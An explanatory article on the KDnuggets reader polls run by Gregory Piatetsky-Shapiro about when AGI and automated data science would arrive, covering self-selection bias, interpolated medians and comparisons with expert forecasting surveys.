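# Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro and the KDnuggets polls on AGI timelines and AI risk

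## Piatetsky-Shapiro, KDnuggets and how its reader polls worked

Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro is a computer scientist who founded KDnuggets, a newsletter and later a website for professional data analysts, and edited it from 1993 to 2021. His field is data mining, the search for valid and useful patterns in large databases. From 2000 on, he ran short reader polls, mostly about software, methods and jobs. In March 2002 he asked when robots would be smarter than humans. Over the next two decades he returned to the subject several times, asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can), the dangers of such machines and the automation of his readers' own work. The answers are a record of what working data miners expected of AI. In an interview with KDnuggets (2023), he said that people usually date the first notable success of deep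 learning, the family of neural-network methods behind today's AI systems, to 2012, ten years after the record starts. How reliable the record is depends on who voted and how, and both follow from the site's history.

### From a database query to a website

Piatetsky-Shapiro received his doctorate from New York University in 1984 with a dissertation on self-organizing database systems, according to his biography page, KDnuggets' *Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro*. A year later he joined GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company. KDnuggets' *Personal History and Nuggets of Experience* (2021) gives his own account of what followed. While trying to make database queries run faster, he found a pattern in the data that let him speed up one query by a factor of 100,000, and he wondered whether software could find such patterns by itself. Statisticians at the time disparaged the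 idea as "data fishing" or "data dredging", since a search through enough data will turn up patterns by chance. He thought proper statistics could guard against this. He also disliked the term "data mining" and coined "knowledge discovery in databases" (KDD), which emphasized the result.

His managers were not interested. One told him that SQL, the standard language for querying databases, had already solved the problem. Partly to change their minds, he organised a workshop, KDD-89, and invited participants to Detroit for 20 August 1989 (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 1989, *IJCAI-89 Workshop on Knowledge Discovery in Databases*). It was the best-attended workshop at IJCAI, a major international AI conference, and GTE approved his project.

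More workshops followed in 1991 and 1993, but Piatetsky-Shapiro felt that one meeting every two years could not build a community. In *KDnuggets 10 year anniversary*, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003) recalled that he emailed the first issue of a newsletter to the 50 participants of the 1993 workshop in Washington, D.C., on 20 July, right after the workshop. A companion website at GTE followed in 1994. When he left GTE for a startup in February 1997, he moved the site to its own domain, www.kdnuggets.com, and the new address appeared in the 28 February newsletter (KDnuggets, 1997).

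He did all this unpaid until late 1999, when the startup's clients froze new projects to deal with the Y2K software problem and the firm cut his salary. He then tried putting advertisements on the site. The larger company that had bought the startup collapsed in 2001, and after that he made his living from advertising and consulting. In his 2021 history, he thanks the most frequent advertisers, including RapidMiner, SAS, SPSS and Salford Systems, all makers of data-mining software whose products were also options in the site's best-known poll.

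The readership changed a good deal over the years, so KDnuggets polls from 2002 and 2018 drew on quite different crowds. By August 2003 the newsletter had over 11,500 subscribers in about 90 countries. The website had stalled at around 30,000 visitors a month by 2009, and in November of that year Piatetsky-Shapiro began to publish new posts daily. A profile by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, counted over 770,000 unique visitors in the whole of 2013. By 2021 the site had more than 800,000 in a month, and he acknowledged that it now ran more tutorials and opinions for beginners. At the end of that year he handed the editorship to Matthew Mayo, a colleague since 2016.

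### How a poll ran

The 2002 robot poll shows how the polls usually ran. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002), in *New Poll*, announced it in the newsletter on 4 March, explained that a new book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks had prompted the question, and sent readers to the website to vote. The poll had one question with six fixed answers and, below it, a space for signed comments. Voting closed on 19 March. The next day Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002), in *Poll results*, gave the percentages and summarised the comments on both sides. He then added his own opinion under the heading "From the Editor". His opinion and his readers' votes are easy to tell apart in these reports, though people who quote the polls do not always have reason to separate the two.

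Later polls followed the same pattern. Most ran for two to three weeks, and KDnuggets published the results soon afterwards, according to the Revolutions blog post *What data science software tools do you use?*. The results articles grew longer. For its AGI poll, KDnuggets (2018) published a definition of AGI, the share of votes for each of six answers, a chart by region and two selected comments.

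Piatetsky-Shapiro asked only one question because, he explained, surveys with many questions get far fewer responses. He made this point in a comment under Abbott Analytics' *KDnuggets 2007 Poll* (2007), a post on a data-mining blog, where he also admitted that his software poll was "not perfect". With only one question, he could not also ask what voters meant by "smarter" or how sure they were. Some later polls collected a little more information, such as the voter's experience or type of employer.

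Only a small share of the polls concerned the future of AI. KDnuggets ran 24 polls in 2002. Besides the one about robots, one asked whether software would reliably detect lies in written text within five years, and another whether data mining could predict the S&P 500 share index. Most of the rest dealt with tools, techniques, income and conferences, with occasional exceptions such as "Do you believe in God?" The KDnuggets list for 2007 also has 24 polls, and the only technology forecast among them concerned the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. The main poll each year was about software. It asked readers which tools they had used and let them tick as many as applied, up to a limit in some years.

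### Who votes, and what that does to the result

Anyone who visited the site could vote, which exposed the polls to what survey researchers call self-selection bias. Suppose half of a site's 1,000 readers expect human-level AI soon and half do not. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second vote, the poll receives 50 votes for "soon" and 25 against, a two-to-one result from an evenly split readership. A site with 100,000 readers voting at the same rates would receive a hundred times as many votes and publish the same wrong result.

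Readers noticed the problem early. An anonymous commenter on the Abbott Analytics post called the polls "unscientific" and their results "practically meaningless". Another commenter accepted that the polls were biased but replied that they still reflected the interests of the KDnuggets crowd. The second view is more reasonable, provided that "the KDnuggets crowd" means the readers who chose to vote.

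The software poll offers the best evidence of what motivated voters can do, because companies had a stake in it. In May 2017 Atabarezz, a user of the commercial data-analysis package Alteryx, posted *KDnuggets poll* (2017) on the company's online forum. Atabarezz asked why members should not encourage the Alteryx community to vote for Alteryx, tagged four of them, and pasted in the standings so far, which showed 218 votes across all the tools and one for Alteryx. Atabarezz had voted for Alteryx and ten other tools. KDnuggets' *New Leader, Trends, and Surprises in Analytics, Data Science, Machine Learning Software* (2017) reported that Alteryx finished with 5.3% of voters, up from 3.0% the year before, and KDnuggets' full count gave it 152 of 2,881 voters. The early standings are too small a sample to compare with that result. Voters in this poll named 6.1 tools each on average, so the 218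 votes came from roughly 36 people, and one voter among 36 is already about 3%.

The rise from 2016 to 2017 does not prove that the appeal worked. The only reply in the thread came from its author, and Alteryx users may have heard of the poll in other ways. Such an appeal was not unusual, as four years earlier Tapan (2013) had asked users of the rival software SAS to vote and to pass the link around their organisations so that SAS would be "well represented".

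Stronger evidence comes from products whose makers seem to have campaigned less. In KDnuggets' *Analytics, Data mining, Big Data software used* (2012), the share of voters using Salford Systems' tools fell from 10.6% to 1.1% in a single year, and the share using 11 Ants Analytics fell from 5.6% to 0.5%. It is unlikely that nine in ten users dropped a product within a year, and KDnuggets thought the likely cause was that the two vendors had done less to get their users to vote. The comparison is imperfect because KDnuggets also changed the poll that year, requiring voters to confirm an email address and removing over 100 votes it considered "unnatural".

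KDnuggets (2018) let vendors ask their users to vote, but banned automated voting and links that registered a vote for one tool only. In *What Analytics, Data Mining, Data Science software/tools you used in the past* (2014), the site had already reported throwing out votes from a page that one vendor had built with its own product as the sole option. Such rules stop ballot-stuffing but not self-selection, since a thousand honest users who vote because a company emailed them still distort the result. One reader objected in 2017 that vendors' appeals are fair only if every vendor makes them, and that some cannot, presumably because free tools often have no company behind them.

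Organised campaigns are much less likely in the AI polls, because no firm had a product to promote in a question about when machines will match humans. Strong feelings could still have a similar effect, since someone who finds the idea of thinking machines thrilling or absurd has more reason to vote than someone who has never given it much thought. Voters could also see the standings before the poll closed, as the Alteryx post shows for 2017. On the second day of the robot poll, a commenter in KDnuggets' *When will robots be smarter than humans* (2002) quoted the running share for "never" and scolded everyone who had voted otherwise.

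The mix of voters could also shift quickly. Asia supplied 10% of the voters in the May 2017 software poll and 23% of those in the AGI poll that KDnuggets reported the following January. Asian voters expected AGI sooner than the others, so the overall figure depended in part on how many of them voted. Piatetsky-Shapiro wrote for working data miners, but some voters had little or no experience in the field. In *Poll Results*, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2001) asked readers about their data-mining experience, and 27% of 362 voters had none while another 28% had one or two years.

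The polls on AI's future ranged from 144 votes, for KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009), to somewhat over 1,200, for the AGI poll. In a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage near 50% is roughly 1 divided by the square root of n, or about 8 percentage points for 144 votes and 3 for 1,200. The KDnuggets voters were not a random sample, so these margins are best read as a minimum. Even in a random sample, a five-point gap between two groups in a small poll would mean little. The results articles give only the votes, not how many people saw the question without voting, so we can't calculate a response rate, which would help in judging how selective the voting was.

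For these reasons the polls are poor evidence of what all data miners believed at any one date, but better evidence of the range of opinion in an engaged technical audience. Large differences between polls are worth attention if changes in wording, options or readership could not easily have produced them.

### How to compute an interpolated median

Fixed answers also make a poll less precise, since a voter who ticks "21 to 50 years" may have 22 years in mind or 49. The median, which is the middle answer when the votes are sorted from earliest to latest, is therefore also a range. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002), in *Poll Results*, reported such a median when he asked when the data-mining job market would recover. Of 166 voters, 7% chose the first quarter of 2002, 16% the second and 27% the third. These add up to exactly half, so he put the median "between Q3 and Q4".

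Usually the halfway point falls inside a range, and an interpolated median estimates where. The method assumes that the votes within each range are spread evenly across it. Take an invented poll in which 80 people say when some technology will arrive:

| Answer | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 18 | 18 |
| 11–20 years | 14 | 32 |
| 21–50 years | 24 | 56 |
| More than 50 years | 14 | 70 |
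| Never | 10 | 80 |

Half of 80 is 40. The first two ranges hold 32 votes, so the halfway point lies 8 votes into the third range, which holds 24. Eight is a third of 24. The third range runs from the end of year 20 to the end of year 50, a width of 30 years, and a third of that is 10. The interpolated median is 20 + 10 = 30 years. As a formula:

median = L + w × (N/2 − F) / f

Here L is the lower limit of the range that contains the halfway point, w is the width of that range, and f is the number of votes in it. N is the total number of votes, and F is the number of votes in all earlier ranges.

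The example counts "never" as later than any date, which keeps those ten people in the calculation. Without them, N is 70, the halfway point comes only 3 votes into the third range, and the median drops by more than six years to 23.75 years, even though no voter has changed an answer. A "don't know" vote has no place in the order from early to late, so it has to be removed before the count begins.

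The assumption of even spread can also fail. People like round numbers, and if most of the 24 voters in the third range were thinking of 25 years, the true median would lie near 25. The votes show only that the median is between 20 and 50 years. If the halfway point falls in an open-ended answer such as "more than 50 years", the formula gives no figure because the range has no upper limit.

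## Polls on when machines will match human intelligence

### The robot poll of March 2002

In the book that prompted the 2002 robot poll, Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, argued that researchers would soon create robots able to rival or surpass human intellect. Piatetsky-Shapiro asked his readers when they thought this would happen, "if ever". Of the 361 voters, 176 (49%) chose "never". Another 44 (12%) chose "in 25 years", 50 (14%) "in 50 years", 47 (13%) "in 100 years" and 25 (7%) "in 1000 years or more". The remaining 19 (5%) did not know.

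Of the 342 voters who didn't choose "don't know", fewer than half (166) gave a date. The median vote is therefore "never", and the poll has no median year. Among the 166 who gave a date, the interpolated median is about 44.5 years, or 2046, if we treat each option as an upper limit.

Some of the disagreement was about what "smarter" meant. F.W. Poley thought engineers already knew enough to build a machine that would beat humans on overall measured intelligence. Jules Gilbert thought wisdom and values would always be unique to people, because God made them. But Gilbert also accepted that machines could soon plan a legal case, choose a therapy or build an AI system "capable of improving and replacing itself". Someone with the same expectations but a narrower idea of intelligence could have chosen 25 years as their answer.

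J Cheng commented that if people can build robots superior to themselves, those robots can build better ones, and so on until "the whole universe would be solved". Writers on AI call this process an intelligence explosion. Cheng did not believe the universe would ever be solved and offered the argument as a reason for doubt. It is a weak reason because the process could stop well short of solving everything and still leave humans far behind.

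Kosmas Karadimitriou was surprised that half of such technically aware readers had voted "never", and blamed the habit of expecting linear progress. Suppose humans score 1,000,000 on a scale of smartness and robots score 3. If robots gain one point a year, they need about a million years to catch up. With exponential progress, Karadimitriou wrote, they need only 20 to 30 years. Getting from 3 to 1,000,000 takes a little over 18 doublings, so robots would have to double their score every 13 to 20 months to catch up in that time. If their score doubled every ten years, progress would still be exponential, but catching up would take over 180 years.

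AI researchers of the time were no more hopeful than these data miners. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "never" and another 41% "more than 50 years". Only 19% expected it within 50 years, compared with 26% of the KDnuggets voters. Bruce Klein, an AGI enthusiast, got much earlier dates in a 2007 poll that asked 888 people when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts the median between 2030 and 2050.

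### The AGI poll of January 2018

By the time KDnuggets published its AGI poll, the program AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength in chess and Go, and the site's editors thought AGI "seems to be getting closer". Readers could choose among six answers:

| When will AGI be reached? | Share of votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years or less | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| In 11–20 years | 20.1% | 42.6% |
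| In 21–50 years | 23.9% | 66.5% |
| In 51–100 years | 14.3% | 80.8% |
| In more than 100 years | 7.5% | 88.3% |
| Never | 11.7% | 100% |

Two thirds of the voters now expected human-level machines within 50 years, up from about a quarter in 2002. The share for "never" had dropped by 37 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from the new readership and the new question, which asked about AGI rather than robots "smarter" than humans. But performing *any* intellectual task is a demanding test, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. Among voters who gave a date, the median moved only from about 2046 in the robot poll to about 2040 in the AGI poll, so most of the change came from the shrinking share of readers who thought such machines impossible.

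KDnuggets did not ask whether AGI would be followed by a singularity, in which machine intelligence increases exponentially, but both of the comments it selected were about the singularity. Amit Sheth doubted that anyone reading would live to see it. A commenter called trylks argued that companies had no profitable path towards it, since they could already hire people cheaply through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Some voters may therefore have been thinking of the singularity rather than AGI as KDnuggets defined it, and they would have tended to choose later dates.

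About 60% of Asian voters expected AGI within 20 years, so their median answer was in the 11–20 year range. Voters in North America and Europe gave similar answers to each other, with medians in the 21–50 year range. Asian voters cast 23% of the votes, so the figures imply that about 37% of the other voters expected AGI within 20 years.

### Why the median is either 2047 or 2040

KDnuggets reported the median only as "21 to 50 years". Interpolating within that range gives a median of about 29 years, which falls in 2047 when counted from January 2018. The first two answers received 42.6% of the votes and the third received 23.9%, so the median lies 7.4 percentage points into the third answer. That is 31% of the way through a 30-year range, or 9.3 years past the 20-year mark.

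Leaving out "never" makes the median considerably earlier, at about 22 years, or 2040. The other answers make up 88.3% of the votes, so the halfway point is 44.15%, which falls 1.55 points into the third answer.

Removing the 11.7% who voted "never" lowers the halfway mark by half that amount, 5.85 percentage points. The fewer votes there are per year around that mark, the more this shift changes the date. The third answer has 23.9% of the votes spread over 30 years, or about 0.8 points a year, so 5.85 points equal more than seven years. In the first answer, with 2.25 points a year, the same shift would have moved the date by less than three years.

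Half of all voters expected AGI by 2047, but among only those who thought AGI was possible, half expected it by 2040.

The regional mix has a smaller effect. If only 10% of the votes had come from Asia, as in the software poll of May 2017, and the share for "21–50 years" had stayed the same, the median across all votes would have been about 2051.

### Did the readers agree with the experts?

KDnuggets wrote that a range of 20 to 50 years, or 2038 to 2068 counting from the poll, was "in line with predictions from other experts". Researchers had carried out three large expert surveys in the previous six years. All three were about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but they did not all define it the same way.

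Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They contacted attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Attendees of the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors. The most cited authors' median for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's. Self-selection affects expert surveys too. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time".

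*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Some respondents named years for fixed probabilities, as in the earlier survey, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 45 years, or 2061.

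*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) is the most useful comparison because it is close in time to the AGI poll and also covers laypeople. In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors at AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation, a news and opinion website. These readers chose to click on a survey link, much as KDnuggets voters did. Respondents picked years from a fixed list, and Walsh interpolated between those years to get the medians.

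| Poll or survey | What the machine must do | Year for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | AI experts 2061, robotics experts 2065, non-experts 2039 |
| KDnuggets, 2018 | Any intellectual task that a human can do | 2047, or 2040 without "never" (median vote) |

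All the expert dates lie between 2038 and 2068, so KDnuggets was right about the range. That is a weak test, however, because the range also includes Walsh's non-experts, whose date was 22 years earlier than his AI experts'. The KDnuggets poll's interpolated median of 2047 is 14 years earlier than the AI experts' date and 8 years later than the non-experts'. KDnuggets readers agree most closely with Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their averages, and without "never" the KDnuggets median is also 2040.

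The choice of respondents seems to have affected the dates in these surveys more than the definition of HLMI did. Grace and colleagues pointed out that their definition was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which should lead to later dates. But Walsh's AI experts answered Müller and Bostrom's easier question and still arrived at 2061.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that each KDnuggets reader gave one answer with no probability attached. A reader in January 2018 might have seen a 10% chance of AGI by 2027, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2110. That reader could honestly have ticked "10 years or less" as the first realistic date, "21–50 years" as the even-odds date or "51–100 years" as a date by which AGI was very likely. AI Impacts suggests that single answers may mean the same as 50% estimates, but says it is unclear how people understand such questions.

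For the same reason, the share of votes for a date range is not the probability that AGI will arrive in that range. If 100 experts all saw a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and voted for the date by which they thought the odds were even, none would choose "10 years or less". Walsh describes a poll of this kind from March 2016, in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Rodney Brooks, whose book had prompted the 2002 poll, was among the respondents.

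Of the expert surveys before 2018, Etzioni's is the closest in format to the AGI poll, and it does not support KDnuggets' claim. No fellow chose the next ten years, compared with 22.5% of KDnuggets readers, and a quarter of the fellows chose "never", about twice the readers' share. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and which is much harder to reach than AGI. That difference explains some of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking both groups the same question.

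Even close agreement among the readers would not have shown that they were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts have no track record in predicting AGI.

### Expert forecasts since 2023

Experts' forecasts later moved closer to those of KDnuggets readers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey with authors from six publication venues, 1,714 of whom answered the HLMI question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, down from 2060 only a year earlier. The KDnuggets median with all votes included was also 2047, although the researchers were answering the more demanding question. Respondents who had studied in Asia again expected HLMI earlier than the others, by 11 years.

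The match is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on the question's wording. Researchers asked to name years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 14-year gap between KDnuggets readers and Walsh's AI experts. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

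A more recent date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel considered a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

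- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

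The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, much as the KDnuggets date of 2040 leaves out those who voted "never". With an 80% chance of arrival, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts 62.5% at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it is about ten years later than the KDnuggets median with all votes counted.

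The question's form adds some uncertainty because the experts had to predict the panel's future opinion as well as the technology. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question on similar grounds and recommended asking directly for the probability of progress.

Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In a forecasting survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, under the demanding definition of "every task better and more cheaply". Most of them said they had experience in AI, typically five years or less.

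### AI in late 2026 and the "10 years or less" vote

About 270 KDnuggets voters expected AGI by January 2028. That date is still a year away at the end of 2026, but AI has already passed some tests that experts thought were decades away. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI also scored 94% in September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of the year.

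Progress on long software tasks has also been faster than expected. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80% success. The median LEAP expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October, Todd thought models were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year.

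KDnuggets' definition requires the ability to do *any* intellectual task, though, so success in mathematics and programming is not enough. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. This is only weak evidence about what AI can do, because companies take time to adopt new technology, but it suggests that much ordinary office work still needs people.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, almost the same deadline as the poll's first answer. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 and then to speed up progress further.

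Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but disputes the conclusion. METR's evidence concerns automating AI research, and an AI that excels at research could still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from AI research to all other office work as one more research problem, an assumption that METR's report cannot confirm. If Tadepalli is right, AI could outperform its developers in 2027 and still not meet KDnuggets' definition in January 2028.

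## Reader forecasts that can be checked, from the Netflix Prize to automated data science

Nobody can check the AGI forecasts yet, but KDnuggets readers also voted on narrower events. Two of these, the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings and a television quiz match, ended years ago. The readers also predicted when machines would take over their work, and the median date they gave has passed.

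### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-rental company, offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Entrants had about 100 million past ratings to learn from. They gained almost 5% within weeks and then stalled. *Progress in Netflix Prize Competition* (KDnuggets, 2006) suggested five possible explanations, including that the leaders might be hiding their best results and that people's ratings might be too random for anyone to predict much better. KDnuggets then asked readers when a team would reach 10%.

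Almost a third of the voters chose "never", and the median answer among the others was March–April 2007. Piatetsky-Shapiro noted in his report that three teams had just passed 5%, almost on the same day. KDnuggets asked again in November 2007, when the best team stood at 8.46%. About a third again chose "never", and the median answer among the others was July–September 2008. Piatetsky-Shapiro called this date "very reasonable", since the leaders needed only another 1.5 points.

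Gaining those 1.5 points took 19 months. A merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed 10% on 26 June 2009, which gave its rivals 30 days to respond, as IEEE Spectrum's *Eye on the Prize* explained. Netflix awarded the team the prize on 21 September and said the winning entry had arrived 24 minutes before the deadline.

Readers who gave a date were too optimistic in both polls. In 2006 they expected a wait of about five months, and it took 31. In 2007 they expected nine months, and it took 19. The "never" voters were also wrong, but their votes improved the overall forecast. *Netflix Grand Prize* (KDnuggets, 2007) pointed out that counting "never" as "2009 or later" moves the 2006 median to 2008, which reduces the error from over two years to between 6 and 18 months.

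The readers' optimism more likely came from extrapolating the early gains than from ignorance of the contest. Of the 88 readers who voted in KDnuggets' October 2006 poll, *Netflix Prize*, half had the ratings data or planned to get it, and 12 of them meant to make a big effort to win. The early gains came much more easily than the later ones. In InformationWeek's *Lessons from the Netflix Prize competition*, Piatetsky-Shapiro said that progress had slowed significantly after about 7%. He had also expected information about genre, actors and directors to help, but Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, told him he had used none of it.

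### Watson on *Jeopardy!*

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against two human champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Before the match, 156 readers voted on who would win in KDnuggets' *IBM Watson vs Humans in Jeopardy* (2011). Watson got 94 votes (60%) and the humans 50 (32%), while 12 readers (8%) were not sure. Watson won, as the majority had predicted, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

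Piatetsky-Shapiro wrote that even if IBM lost the match, it would win soon, "because computers are getting smarter and faster, and humans are not". He also mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of full AI in less than 50 years. In a later comment that KDnuggets published with the results, he called Watson's performance a "fantastic achievement". He thought the public seemed unimpressed because non-technical people had seen so many science-fiction films that they believed AI already existed.

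### The 2015 poll on automating data science

In May 2015 KDnuggets asked when "most expert-level Predictive Analytics/Data Science tasks" then done by people would be automated. The results appeared in KDnuggets' *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?*:

| When? | Votes | Share | Running total of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (it already happened) | 13 | 5.1% | 13 |
| In 1–2 years | 10 | 3.9% | 23 |
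| In 2–5 years | 35 | 14% | 58 |
| In 5–10 years | 72 | 28% | 130 |
| In 10–20 years | 42 | 16% | 172 |
| In 20–50 years | 20 | 7.8% | 192 |
| In more than 50 years | 16 | 6.3% | 208 |
| Never | 48 | 18.8% | 256 |

KDnuggets gave the total as 255, one fewer than the sum of the votes, a difference too small to matter. About 51% of the voters expected automation within ten years, a majority that would have disappeared if three of them had chosen a later answer. The median, interpolated within the 5–10 year range, is about 9.8 years, or spring 2025. Without the "never" votes, it is 8.2 years, or summer 2023.

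Katharina Morik, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the answer depended on what "expert-level" meant. As software takes over parts of the work, she argued, people call the part above it "expert-level", so the standard keeps rising until it covers "all science and philosophy". The forecast can hardly ever come true on that definition, however much work machines do. Brian Stamper proposed, presumably as a joke, taking the winning answer, say 5–10 years, and defining expert-level skills as whatever machines will be able to do by then, which would make the forecast true by definition.

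Piatetsky-Shapiro replied that "expert-level" should mean what PhD-level data scientists did at the time, including those without a PhD. His definition lets anyone now check the forecast against a fixed standard, the work of 2015. He added that the results "still stand", but this is less certain because he gave the definition only after the vote. Some of the 48 readers who chose "never" may have had a rising standard like Morik's in mind.

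### The same question in 2020

KDnuggets asked again in February and March 2020, when many companies were selling automated machine learning (AutoML), software that chooses, builds and tunes predictive models with little human work. In *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020), 58% of 636 voters expected most expert-level tasks to be automated within ten years. The median forecast was about 8–9 years, or 2028–29.

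Almost five years had passed, but the expected wait had shortened by only about one year. If readers had kept to the date forecast in 2015, the new median wait would have been about five years. KDnuggets asked whether AI would "always be 5-10 years away".

This time voters also said how many AutoML projects they had done. About half had done none.

| | No AutoML projects | One or more | Two or more |
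|---|---|---|---|
| Already automated | 7.2% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Within 5 years, including "now" | 30.3% | 36.3% | 38.2% |
| Within 10 years, including "now" | 57.3% | 59.1% | 57.6% |
| Never | 16.2% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Interpolated median | 8.6 years | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |

Readers who had used AutoML were more likely to choose either extreme, though their median forecast was nearly the same as other readers'. Seeing the software build a good model in an hour may convince some users that the job is already automated, while seeing it build a useless model from badly chosen data may convince others that it never will be. But only about 200 voters had done two or more projects, too few for the four-point gap in the share answering "never" to mean much.

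### Why more readers said "never" to automated data science than to AGI

Voters were more likely to say "never" about automating data science than about AGI. About 18% of all voters in 2020 and 18.8% in 2015 said that most expert-level data science would never be automated, compared with 11.7% who said "never" in the 2018 AGI poll. The share should be no higher for data science, because AGI could, by definition, do data science.

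Different people voted in each poll, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The AGI poll had a larger share of voters from Asia, and in 2020 only 9% of Asian voters chose "never". But this explains little of the gap, because if Asia's share of the 2020 voters had been 23%, as in the AGI poll, "never" would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The topic may have mattered more, since a question about AGI probably attracts AI enthusiasts, while a question about AutoML attracts people who worry about their jobs.

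Professional self-regard is another possible cause. People know the difficult parts of their own work well and may think that a machine could do other people's jobs but not theirs. In 2020 far fewer students than working data scientists chose "never", which fits this explanation, but experienced people may also have known better what the software could not do.

The wording may also have contributed. A reader could expect machines to become *able* to do the work but doubt that companies would let them, or could share Morik's view that the standard keeps rising. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a much later date for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. They were not a self-selected group of data scientists defending their profession, so the wording probably explains part of the gap among KDnuggets readers too.

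### Polls on demand for data scientists

KDnuggets did not ask about jobs in either automation poll, despite the word "unemployed" in the 2015 headline. In 2017 it asked when demand for data scientists and machine-learning experts would begin to decline. Nearly 1,200 people voted, according to KDnuggets' *When Will Demand for Data Scientists/Machine Learning Experts Peak?*. The most common answer was 4–6 years, and the median was 8–9 years, or about 2025–26.

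Piatetsky-Shapiro thought the demand for data scientists had "a feel of a bubble" and that a peak in four to nine years was reasonable. He feared mass unemployment more broadly, but he did not expect data scientists to lose their jobs when the bubble burst. He expected their work to become an ordinary occupation with stable salaries, as web development had.

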